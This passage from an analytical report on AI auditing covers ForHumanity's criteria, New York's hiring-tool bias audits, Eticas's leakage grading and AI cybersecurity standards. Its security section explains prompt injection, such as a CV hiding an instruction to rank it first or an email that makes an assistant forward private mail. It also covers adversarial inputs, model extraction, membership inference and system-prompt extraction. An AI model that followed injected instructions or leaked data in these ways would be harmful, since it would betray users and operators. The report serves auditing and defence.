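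The procurement guidance is hard to reconcile with that position. Besides meeting legal requirements, a vendor needs only one of three assurances: ForHumanity's own cybersecurity certificate, ISO 27001 or version 2.0 of the NIST framework. If the general frameworks miss some attacks on AI, a vendor with only an ISO 27001 certificate may have done nothing about them.

Security also has its own risk assessment. The committee responsible for "algorithmic risk" does not cover security, because ForHumanity's definition of that term excludes it. However, the 2021 submission puts one security-related item, defending against attacks through the points where data enter a system, under data control.

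ForHumanity doesn't require its cybersecurity scheme for hiring tools. It now divides its criteria into modules, and *CORE AAA System Governance* describes the CORE module, on governance and accountability, as the prerequisite for all the others. Under the January draft, a hiring tool needs either CORE or the EU AI Act scheme to be certified. ForHumanity only suggests adding its schemes for cybersecurity, accessibility and GDPR. Either required scheme probably brings in some security requirements, since Article 15 of the Act covers cybersecurity. But the draft's examples of hiring-tool risks, which range from opaque processes to failures of monitoring, include no attacks.

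Making GDPR optional in the 2026 draft is even odder. In its 2023 manual, ForHumanity calls it "nonsensical" to consider the AI Act without GDPR, especially for a system that uses personal data, as hiring tools do, and requires certification under both. ForHumanity may still make the two documents consistent before it finalizes the draft.

### Yes-or-no criteria

Each criterion must have a yes-or-no answer, and an auditor can't certify a company as partly compliant. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* argues that auditors are liable for their verdicts, so a vague criterion pushes them to presume that the company doesn't comply.

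This lets companies know beforehand what they will have to show, gives auditors less room to be generous to a good client, and lets readers compare certificates from different firms. It also resembles the part of financial auditing that ForHumanity most wants to copy, where investors accept audited accounts without checking the figures themselves.

A "yes" can mean several things, though, depending on the wording of the criterion:

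- SHALL marks a requirement, and a company that doesn't meet it doesn't comply.
- SHOULD marks a recommendation. The company complies by following it, or by documenting that it accepted the risk of not following it and why.
- MAY marks a free choice. The company complies by documenting what it chose, with the pros and cons.

A company can therefore comply with a SHOULD criterion either by fixing a problem or by explaining in writing why it didn't.

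Yes-or-no criteria favour things that either exist or don't, such as a committee, a policy or a log. The forms of evidence that ForHumanity accepts do too. Seven of the eight listed in its guidance are records of some sort: contracts, correspondence, employee handbooks, logs, procedure manuals, diagrams and public disclosures. The eighth is "physical testing", which can mean technical tests but also documentation of interviews or of a look at the interface. For its criteria on bias, control and testing, the guidance specifies an internal procedure manual. The certifying body may ask for stronger evidence than the guidance lists, but not weaker.

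A yes-or-no criterion can include a measurement, as in "is the impact ratio at least 0.8?" But it is hard to agree on a number that suits both a hiring tool in one country and a medical system in another, and ForHumanity often leaves this to the company. Carrier and colleagues, for example, ask for "contextually sufficient" validity, accuracy and reliability before a system goes live. Somebody still has to decide what is sufficient, so much of the ambiguity that the yes-or-no form was meant to remove remains.

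ForHumanity is assembling a library of good and bad examples to help auditors with such decisions. Its index, the *Body of Knowledge*, marks the general guidance on accuracy, validity and reliability as completed, but the entries on validity tests, reliability tests and disparate impact reviews as not started. The index may be out of date, but if it is current, auditors have the least help with the questions that require the most judgment.

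The criteria work worst for matters of degree. Suppose an auditor finds that the stop button on a warehouse robot works but takes forty seconds. Unless somebody has set a limit in advance, the auditor has no good way to report the delay under the criterion, because the button does stop the robot.

### Model risk and safety in the longer list

Shortly after presenting the five categories, Carrier and colleagues give a list of seven potential risks of AI. It doesn't match the five.

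| Risk in the list of seven | Closest of the five categories |
|---|---|
| Types of bias | Bias |
| Legal and regulatory risk | None; it spans bias, privacy and unfair business practices |
| Ethical risk | Ethics |
| Model risk | None; validity and reliability come under trust, as part of safety |
| Cybersecurity risk | Cybersecurity |
| Control and safety risk | Trust |
| Privacy breaches and failures | Privacy |

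The list of seven leaves out trust, which makes sense because a loss of trust usually results from something else going wrong. It does include model risk, which covers poor validity, reliability and accuracy, a mismatch between the model and its purpose, and "concept drift", where the relationship between inputs and outputs changes over time. These are among the most common ways for an AI system to hurt somebody. If a medical system recommends the wrong dose, a reader can classify the error directly as model risk on the longer list, but has to go through trust, then safety, then validity in the five categories.

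An audit firm that picks its team from the five category names might not think to include an engineer who can judge whether a model is accurate, because the word "trust" doesn't suggest the need for one. The working headings in ForHumanity's 2026 guidance reduce this problem by giving testing and control their own sections, but they don't help companies and auditors who borrow only the five names.

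### Testing the finished system

In the 2021 submission, Carrier and colleagues support testing the outputs of AI systems already on the market, which they compare to the work of the US National Transportation Safety Board. But for production-ready systems, they put any such testing outside the scope of the audit criteria, apart from checks on validity, reliability and performance indicators.

The criteria don't require anyone to attack the finished product to see whether it breaks, or to search it for harmful behaviour that the company's indicators don't measure. This exclusion is stated openly, and there is a case for it, since such testing is expensive, needs different experts and rarely produces a clear yes or no. But a certificate shouldn't reassure anyone about hazards that only these tests would reveal.

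In its 2026 guidance, ForHumanity asks for more testing than before and tells buyers to set standards for a vendor's test plan and test report. The tests should cover foreseeable scenarios, human intervention and the return to an earlier version. The vendor should explain how it has dealt with the risks found in its failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each part could fail and what would follow. The vendor must also confirm that the test team was independent.

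However, the vendor runs these tests, and the buyer and any auditor mostly read about them. In the January draft, ForHumanity still describes its project as adapting financial audits into "process audits", so the emphasis on how a company works doesn't seem to have changed.

### The reply to the charge of narrowness

ForHumanity has two answers to critics who find five categories too few. The first is that its audits consider a broad range of risks. Carrier and colleagues want companies to examine risks to themselves, individuals, society and the environment, and to disclose the "residual risk" that remains after they have done what they can to reduce those risks.

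For society, ForHumanity describes an assessment of systems that might spread everywhere, such as large language models and facial recognition. The assessment covers a system's type, market share, environmental impact, how much authority people think it has, and whether they can control their participation. Some of these measures have thresholds, and crossing one triggers a new assessment. This is sensible because a product that is harmless with a thousand users can become a serious risk with a billion.

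The work on societal risk and on new and emerging threats looks unfinished. ForHumanity introduces societal risk analysis on its risk management page, but marks the templates for both topics as "to be created". It covers the environment slightly better, with procurement guidance that suggests buyers ask vendors about emissions, water use and disposal.

The four directions classify risks by who gets hurt, but much of the worry about narrow categories is about how the harm happens. Knowing that a corrupted medical model is a risk to individuals doesn't prompt an auditor to check where its data came from. Residual risk has a similar weakness, because a company can only disclose risks that somebody there has thought of.

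ForHumanity's criteria are open to revision. Anyone may join ForHumanity and comment on the audit rules word by word, and the organization records the comments publicly until it locks a version. Carrier told Brunner that a curator would look for consensus on each rule and track dissent, and that a governing board would see both before voting. Under the 2022 taxonomy, ForHumanity will revise the list of categories when a risk or incident doesn't map usefully to an existing control.

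This is more openness than most framework writers offer. A contributor who knows about a missing hazard can do something about it, though such a contributor may not turn up. Carrier and colleagues describe the criteria's contributors as AI and AI ethics experts, attorneys, practitioners, philosophers, designers and developers. Some may well know about security, but the list doesn't include security experts. ForHumanity's pool of contributors has grown, by its own figures, from several hundred in 2021 to more than 3,200 in 2026, while the five categories have stayed the same.

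## How bias and privacy are turned into tests

Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticize almost all AI risk taxonomies for listing risks without providing a way to test a system for them. Their own procedure for grading leaks of personal data produces a number, and New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires one, but both numbers cover much less than the risk categories they come from.

### The impact ratio

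Under New York's Local Law 144, the auditor calculates impact ratios by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70.

Many tools score candidates and let the employer choose the passing score. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest group's share. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that this is unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, giving a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the published ratio is still 1.

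A low impact ratio doesn't establish why a group does worse. The tool may mark women down for being women, or fewer of the women who applied may have the experience the job requires. To tell these apart, a tester can change only the name on an application and see whether the decision changes. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make decisions about people, does this with invented profiles. A changed decision shows that the name alone was responsible, but it doesn't show how real applicants fare. The benchmark also compares scores, because a name can lower a score without changing the decision. *AgentFairBench* recommends that a complete audit report the impact ratio, the changed decisions and the gap in scores, while New York requires only the impact ratio.

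### Which groups the law counts

Besides ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, the law requires ratios for combinations of the two, such as Black women, which is a real strength. Imagine a tool that assesses 100 people in each of four groups:

| Group | Advanced |
|---|---|
| Black men | 60 |
| Black women | 40 |
| White men | 40 |
| White women | 60 |

Men and women both advance at 50%, as do Black and white applicants, so every ratio by sex or race alone is 1, but the ratio for Black women is 0.67.

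The law leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, although employers have long discriminated on all three. The city consulted on two drafts of its rule in 2022 and 2023, according to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the public comments which found that industry lobbying contributed to the law's narrow focus on race and sex. Auditors could add other groups, but nearly all the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the required ones.

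The exemption for groups below 2% of the data often removes Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and American Indians and Alaska Natives. Leaving out tiny groups makes statistical sense because, with ten applicants, one more success raises the selection rate by ten percentage points. But the exemption depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. In a sample of a million applicants, an auditor could drop a group of 19,000 people, which is more than enough for a reliable rate.

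Some uses of hiring software need no audit. NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ for employers, explains that the city's law covers only people who have applied for a specific position or whom the employer is considering for promotion. Using a tool to search a bank of CVs and decide whom to invite to apply is therefore exempt, even though the people it passes over may never hear about the job.

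In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues avoid the law's own term, "bias audit", because these audits measure only disparate impact, and only for race and gender. They prefer "disparate impact audit". Eticas's taxonomy gives a rough idea of how much else the word "bias" could cover. Under unequal outcomes for protected groups, which is only one part of its bias category, it lists four mechanisms:

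- uneven distribution of opportunities such as jobs and credit
- compounded disadvantage for people who belong to several protected groups
- worse service for some groups
- designs that exclude people with disabilities

New York's ratios measure how opportunities are distributed and how race and sex combine to compound disadvantage. They are unlikely to reveal whether a video interview tool misunderstands applicants who stammer.

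It makes sense for a hiring law to concentrate on who gets hired, but audits in general have a similar focus. According to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), prominent audits of decisions by language models examine consequential settings such as hiring and child protection, while harms such as stereotyping also occur in mundane interactions. An auditor who modeled a "bias" test for a general-purpose chatbot on the New York method would miss most of the harms in these everyday interactions.

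### No pass mark

Employers don't have to reach any particular ratio. NYC DCWP tells them that the law requires no specific action, whatever the audit finds. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the city's Commission on Human Rights handles those complaints.

The 0.8 figure common in these audits comes from the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues describe it as a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has used to spot possible adverse impact, not the legal standard for discrimination. Under this rule, the 0.70 in the example above would be a warning sign.

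There are reasonable arguments against a fixed pass mark. The same ratio can result from discrimination in one job but not in another, and a company that must reach 0.8 has a reason to look for data that produce that ratio. But without an official verdict, companies issue their own. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit by this firm in which a tool had failed. Another audit used no real applicants and showed all its results in green on a dashboard.

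### The published audits

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that appeared between July 2023, when enforcement began, and early November 2024. (Two of them work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation.) No official register existed, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of position. Three firms, including BABL AI, where Lam and colleagues work, produced more than half of the reports.

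In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of 386 ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. The samples differ, but the two results are also compatible, because one audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it among the 53%. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that nearly all of its ratios are above 0.8 even if its tool falls below that threshold for some group.

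The reliability of these figures depends on the data used to calculate them. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which the remaining 9% used. The law allows test data when there are too few real records, but the city has set no requirements for that data. In some cases auditors produced fake scores with a random number generator. With enough fake applicants, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1, regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

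An employer may also rely on an audit that pools records from many companies if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. The companies don't need to be hiring for similar jobs. Gerchick and colleagues think the reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same analyses. An applicant who reads one of these reports can't tell how much of it concerns the company that posted it. If one employer in a pool sets a much higher cut-off than the rest, its own ratios could be far worse than the published ones.

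Missing information about applicants is an even bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex. The city doesn't let auditors guess, so these people drop out of the ratios, though the summary must state how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. If x applicants are missing and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

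selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x).

For example, a tool advances 45% of women (90 of 200) and 50% of men, so the ratio for women is 0.90. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 90 ÷ 300, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 190 ÷ 300, or about 63%, and the ratio would be 1.27.

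Where audits disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share fell to 28%. Even at this lower share, many ratios that look reassuring could conceal a problem.

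Auditors also calculate the ratios differently. The law compares each group with the most selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1 under its definition, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did. This was mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups qualify for the comparison. Frameworks that ask for "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficient" robustness will probably produce even more variation, because those terms are less precise than the law's formula.

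### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance*, researchers spent up to 30 minutes looking up each of 391 employers. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of them had open jobs within the city's jurisdiction. The researchers found 14 audit reports and 12 notices telling candidates about a tool, equal to about 5% and 4% of the 267.

Some of the 95% may be within the law because they don't use such tools or use them in ways that fall outside its definition. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight doesn't need an audit. Employers make this assessment themselves, so outsiders who find no audit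 can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Even employers that publish an audit don't always repeat it. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted their results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting, which itself sells these audits.)

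All 32 companies were on researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the comparison shows how closely the city examined published audits. It gives no estimate of how many employers should have published one but didn't.

DCWP relied mostly on complaints to find those employers, which was unlikely to work well because applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect that software played a part in their rejection. Those who did suspect it would have had trouble complaining. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

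DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, strengthen reviews of audits and use the city's technology office more. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. These recommendations were arguably the most likely to uncover employers that had published nothing.

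DCWP has since become a tougher agency. The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new division for data-driven investigations. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though much of the activity it describes concerns pricing, subscriptions and customer service. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

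Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, so stricter enforcement could lead to many more audits, but it wouldn't change what the audits measure. An employer could comply fully and still publish a ratio that uses the wrong cut-off, is calculated from other companies' applicants, and doesn't cover age or disability.

### Leaked personal data, from probe to grade

Eticas's procedure differs from New York's in that it ends with a grade. Galdon Clavell and colleagues demonstrate it on the leakage of personal data, one of the risks under privacy. It has four steps:

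1. A tester runs a *probe*, a procedure designed to make the system fail in a particular way.
2. The tester calculates a *metric* from the results. Here it is the disclosure rate, the share of trials in which the model's output contains the personal data.
3. A table of thresholds converts the rate into a *severity* from 0 to 5.
4. The highest severity among the probes determines the *grade*, from A to E.

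In this example, somebody enters an email address into the text that a language model is working from, and the tester checks whether the model reveals it to somebody else. The three probes, from weakest to strongest, first show the model zero, one and three examples of a model giving away personal data.

| Examples of a leak in the prompt | Disclosure rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
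| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The highest severity is 5, so the grade is E. Eticas also labels how widespread the failure is. This failure is "systemic" because two of the three probes reached severity 3 or above.

The rates come from DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark, and are for a version of GPT-4 from March of that year. They illustrate the method but don't indicate how today's models behave. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe them as a substitute for a live audit, and note that a deployed system behaves differently from a model queried directly by a tester.

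The grade for a category, such as privacy, starts from the worst grade among its risks, with an adjustment for how many of them are a concern. Only one privacy risk had a grade in this demonstration, so the model got an E for privacy as a whole. Galdon Clavell and colleagues warn that this isn't representative. A reader who saw only the overall grade could easily think the tests covered far more than email addresses.

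### Why the worst result counts

The three disclosure rates average 45%, but none of them is close to that figure. The model never discloses the address without encouragement, but usually does after a little. The average hides this increase in disclosure between the first and second probes, which is the most important finding for a company deciding whether to let the public use the model.

Averages are also easy to improve without fixing the model. If an auditor added three more easy probes and the model leaked nothing in any of them, the average would fall from 45% to 22.5%, but the grade would still be E.

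Eticas calculates a separate leak rate for each type of personal data because an average can hide a high rate for one type. A model that leaks 80% of phone numbers but no names or addresses would have an average rate of about 27%. In regulated settings, Galdon Clavell and colleagues would consider raising the severity after even a single leak, because the exposure is itself the harm.

But grading by the worst result makes the grade depend heavily on how hard the auditor tried. With only the weakest probe, this model would have had a severity of 1. An auditor who keeps inventing stronger probes will keep finding worse results, so a company shopping for a good grade would prefer a less thorough auditor. Grades from two audits are comparable only if both used probes of similar strength, and readers can't judge that without knowing what the probes were.

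### Why memorised data is graded more strictly

A model can also leak personal data that it memorised from its training material. To test for this, an auditor might give the model the beginning of a passage it probably saw in training and check whether it continues with somebody's details. Eticas sets lower severity thresholds for memorised data than for data that a user entered. The top score, 5, starts at a rate of 30% rather than 60%.

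Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that users who enter personal data have some idea that they are exposing it, while people whose details were in the training material may not know that the model has those details.

This seems reasonable when users enter their own details, but less so when they enter somebody else's. If a recruiter pastes a candidate's CV into a chatbot, the candidate may not know about it, but will suffer if the chatbot reveals the contents. By Eticas's own reasoning, that case should perhaps get the stricter thresholds. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the thresholds a first attempt that they expect to refine.

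### What Eticas has not tested

The current version of the taxonomy lists four mechanisms by which a system can leak sensitive information. Eticas has designed tests for two, the disclosure of data that a user entered and the memorisation of training data. Two have no tests yet:

- cross-customer contamination, where one customer's data turn up in another customer's results
- system-prompt extraction, where somebody gets the model to reveal the instructions that its operator gave it

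Eticas leaves these in its entry as "empty slots", so readers can see what is missing. Other frameworks could copy this good practice with almost no effort. For example, a company that sells one chatbot to several hospitals would learn from the entry that a good grade doesn't rule out patients' data passing from one hospital to another.

The gaps are larger at the level of whole categories. Eticas defines its method for five core dimensions but has not yet run the full chain for three of them: reliability, governance, and security and misuse (which includes data poisoning). Half of the taxonomy's ten categories, including transparency and agentic AI, are not core dimensions.

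Galdon Clavell and colleagues expect to cover other risks by repeating the same pattern. That may be difficult, because a leaked email address is unusually easy to measure. The tester knows which address to look for, can repeat the trial hundreds of times and can have a program count the leaks. Governance can't be measured this way. If nobody at a company is responsible for reviewing complaints, an auditor has no trial to repeat or rate to calculate and would have to assign a severity by judgment.

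### What Eticas keeps private

Eticas, which sells audits, publishes only part of its method. Anyone may use the public part of its taxonomy, which includes 32 of the 70 subcategories. Eticas discloses the thresholds for leaked personal data as its one complete example. It keeps the tests and thresholds for the other risks private because, it says, they draw on its accumulated experience. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, most specialist auditors publish less. Still, a client graded D for another risk can't tell from the published material what result leads to a D, or whether a slightly different threshold would have made it a C.

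It also makes the empty slots less useful, because outsiders can see them only in the entries that Eticas has published with their mechanisms. For the rest of the catalogue, Eticas also keeps the list of mechanisms private, so readers can't tell which mechanisms lack a test.

Other auditors can attach their own tests to the public categories. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that the results would remain comparable because everyone would use the same risk definitions. But shared definitions only ensure that the category names match, and the tests can still differ. One firm might give a model an A for leakage after simply asking it for an email address, while another gives it an E after showing it three examples of a leak. Both reports would list the grade under the same heading.

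## What the cybersecurity category covers

Some auditors use "cybersecurity" to mean checking the computers, networks and accounts around an AI system, while others mean checking whether an attacker can manipulate the model itself or get secrets out of it. Companies have had standards and certificates for ordinary IT security for decades. Standards and certificates for protecting models from attack are recent, and the EU's most detailed standard for this is still a draft.

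### Ordinary IT security

Information security has three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can see the information, integrity means that it is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised people can get it when they need it. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, draft European standard prEN 18282, adopts these definitions from ISO for AI systems. For a hiring tool, a stolen database of CVs would be a loss of confidentiality, a secretly altered score a loss of integrity, and a crash on the day applications close a loss of availability.

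Four ordinary controls serve these aims:

- Access control limits who can read or change something.
- Encryption scrambles data so that a thief can't read them without the key.
- Logging records who did what and when, which helps people notice and investigate an attack.
- Patching fixes known flaws in software.

AI systems run on ordinary computers, so they need the same security controls as other software. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) includes access control, logging and security updates. HITRUST, a US body that certifies information security, has requirements for encrypting a model's files and the traffic to and from it. An auditor can check most of this from account lists, system settings, log samples and update dates.

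### Why a secure computer can run an insecure model

Suppose a hiring tool passes on all four controls, and an applicant uploads a CV with a hidden instruction telling the model to rank it first. Access control allows the upload because applicants are supposed to submit CVs. Encryption protects the file in transit, but the system has to decrypt it for the model to read. The log shows an ordinary upload. There may also be no patch to install, because the software is working as designed when it passes the CV's text to a model that follows instructions in text.

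*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), explains that generative models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Programmers can usually keep the two apart in ordinary software, but a language model receives both as text, so it may treat a sentence in a CV as an instruction.

Attackers can also exploit what a model learns. A model's behaviour comes from patterns in its training data, so nobody can read it line by line as they would a program. Often no single organisation controls all the data behind a large model. One route to data poisoning is to alter a web page that a developer later collects, which may influence the model without the attacker entering the developer's network.

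Defences against these attacks are also less certain than encryption. Cryptographers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them.

Ordinary security controls still help. Protecting passwords matters because an attacker with an administrator's password doesn't need to trick the model, and query limits slow some attacks. But passing an IT security audit provides little evidence about how the model responds to hostile input.

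### Attacks on models

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often only slightly, to make a model err. The attacker changes the input but not the model, and people may not notice the change. Security specialists also call this kind of attack evasion. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that models misclassified as speed limit signs, and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

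Models can make the same mistakes without an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 paper, notes that unintended changes in a model's output can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes. For example, a self-driving car may drive through a junction without stopping because snow hides the stop sign or because somebody has put a misleading sticker on it. An auditor would probably treat the first error as a robustness problem and the second as a security problem.

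In prompt injection, an attacker gives a language model text that the model follows as an instruction, causing it to act against its intended use. The attacker may type the text in directly, or put it in a document, email or web page that the model will read later, as in the CV example. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user. For example, an email assistant might read a malicious message and forward the user's private correspondence to the attacker.

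Injected instructions can do more harm when the model is an AI agent, because an agent can act on them, for instance by running code. Since existing defences did not stop every technique, Vassilev and colleagues suggested in March 2025 that designers assume an attack may succeed and limit what the model can access. An auditor can therefore ask what a hijacked model could do, as well as how easily somebody could hijack it.

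Model extraction means learning how a model works, or building a substitute for it, by sending it many queries and studying the answers. The attacker generally can't recover an exact copy but may get a model that performs about as well. CEN-CENELEC counts both extraction and direct copying as model theft, though they call for different protection. Access control can keep a thief away from the file containing a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, but it can't simply block queries, because customers need to send them.

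Attackers can also recover information about the training data:

- In training data extraction, they get a model to reproduce passages it has memorised.
- In model inversion, they infer sensitive details of the data from the model's outputs.
- In membership inference, they work out whether a particular record was in the training data.

Membership inference can do harm even if the attacker learns nothing else. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a rare disease, confirming that somebody's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Encrypting the records during training doesn't prevent this, because the information leaks through the finished model.

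Generative models can also leak the instructions their operators give them. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of these instructions for some combinations of model and dataset.

The labels given to these attacks can mislead auditors. Vassilev and colleagues put model extraction under "privacy", following usage in their field, while CEN-CENELEC calls it a confidentiality attack. A privacy auditor who works from data protection law has little reason to look for model extraction, since a company's model is usually a trade secret rather than personal data.

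### What the main instruments ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only law among the main instruments. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the full text. In the table below, a process is something a company must have or do, a control is a particular protection, and a test checks whether a system withstands an attack.

| Instrument | Binding? | Names attacks on models? | What it asks for |
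|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 | Yes, though not prompt injection | Controls, where appropriate |
| prEN 18282 | No, still a draft | Yes | Processes, controls and tests |
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | No | Yes, in the most detail | Nothing; it describes attacks and defences |
| UK code | No | Yes | Processes, controls and security tests |
| HITRUST certification | No | Yes | Mostly controls, with some testing |
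| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | No | 27001 doesn't; 42001 does so at most as examples in guidance | Processes and controls |

#### Article 15

High-risk systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their vulnerabilities. The article requires providers, "where appropriate", to have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Prompt injection probably counts as an adversarial example, but providers have to infer this.

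The article doesn't specify a security test. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, and it requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but neither provision mentions cybersecurity. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a yes-or-no checklist of compliance evidence, includes completed robustness test reports. That is a sensible reading of the article, but an auditor working only from its text could arguably accept well-documented security measures that nobody had tested by attacking them.

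The Act also covers ordinary security. Under one of its recitals, providers should take the underlying IT infrastructure into account as appropriate (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

#### The draft standard

prEN 18282 is meant to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. A provider first identifies the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then selects measures. The draft goes through the five problems in Article 15 one by one, and has a separate section on threats to generative models.

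It also has a chapter on testing, with sections on resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, red-teaming (in which testers act as attackers), acceptance criteria and how much the attacker is assumed to know. The attacker's knowledge matters because a model that withstands an uninformed attacker may fail against one who knows how its defences work.

If a technique in the draft standard prEN 18282 isn't reasonably attainable, providers can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC acknowledges that no set of measures can remove all the risk. The draft leaves conventional IT security to other standards, so complying with it doesn't rule out problems such as weak passwords.

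National standards bodies received the draft for comment in May 2026. Germany's DIN gave the public until 15 July to comment, according to its listing, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The enquiry then closes and the draft goes to a formal vote, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). One catalogue gives a publication date of 12 January 2027, which looks optimistic if the vote is still to come.

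The standard would have full legal effect only after it was published and the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow it could then be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The first standard for high-risk AI to reach this stage was EN 18286, on quality management, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. In November, the EU's ombudswoman called for more openness about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

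An audit report that cites prEN 18282 today should therefore name the May 2026 draft, since the requirements could still change.

#### NIST's taxonomy

Nobody can pass or fail NIST's taxonomy. For each class of attack, Vassilev and colleagues describe known defences and their weaknesses, but they leave it to organisations to decide how much risk to accept. They also leave conventional attacks on IT systems to other taxonomies. An auditor can use theirs to check whether a company's list of threats has obvious gaps. (The draft that NIST released in November seems likely to replace it.)

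Their warnings about testing are at least as useful to auditors. Researchers often test defences under different assumptions, so their results aren't comparable. Many defences look strong until somebody tries a new attack. A test also shows only how a defence performs at one moment, and real attackers may have more time, money or luck than the testers.

Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. They still favour testing before release, because it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack too much trouble for most people. But a report that a model "passed" should state which attacks the model withstood, and when.

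#### The UK code

The UK code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" to mark requirements within its thirteen principles. It requires developers and operators to analyse threats to their systems, and recommends that they include data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference in that analysis. It also requires them to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks.

Developers must test a system as part of a security assessment before they release it, and operators must test it before they deploy it. The UK government recommends but does not require independent testers with skills relevant to AI, and checks on whether a model's outputs let people reverse-engineer it or its training data. The testing requirements don't specify which attacks to try or what counts as a pass, so a company might try to meet them with a conventional test of its website and servers.

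The government also published Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which gives examples for four kinds of system, including a chatbot and a fraud detector. The guide doesn't cover how to verify compliance, because standards bodies have their own process for that. The European standards body ETSI has since turned the thirteen principles into a European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which refers auditors to a separate specification for assessing conformity. This makes the principles easier to audit, though companies still don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

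#### HITRUST

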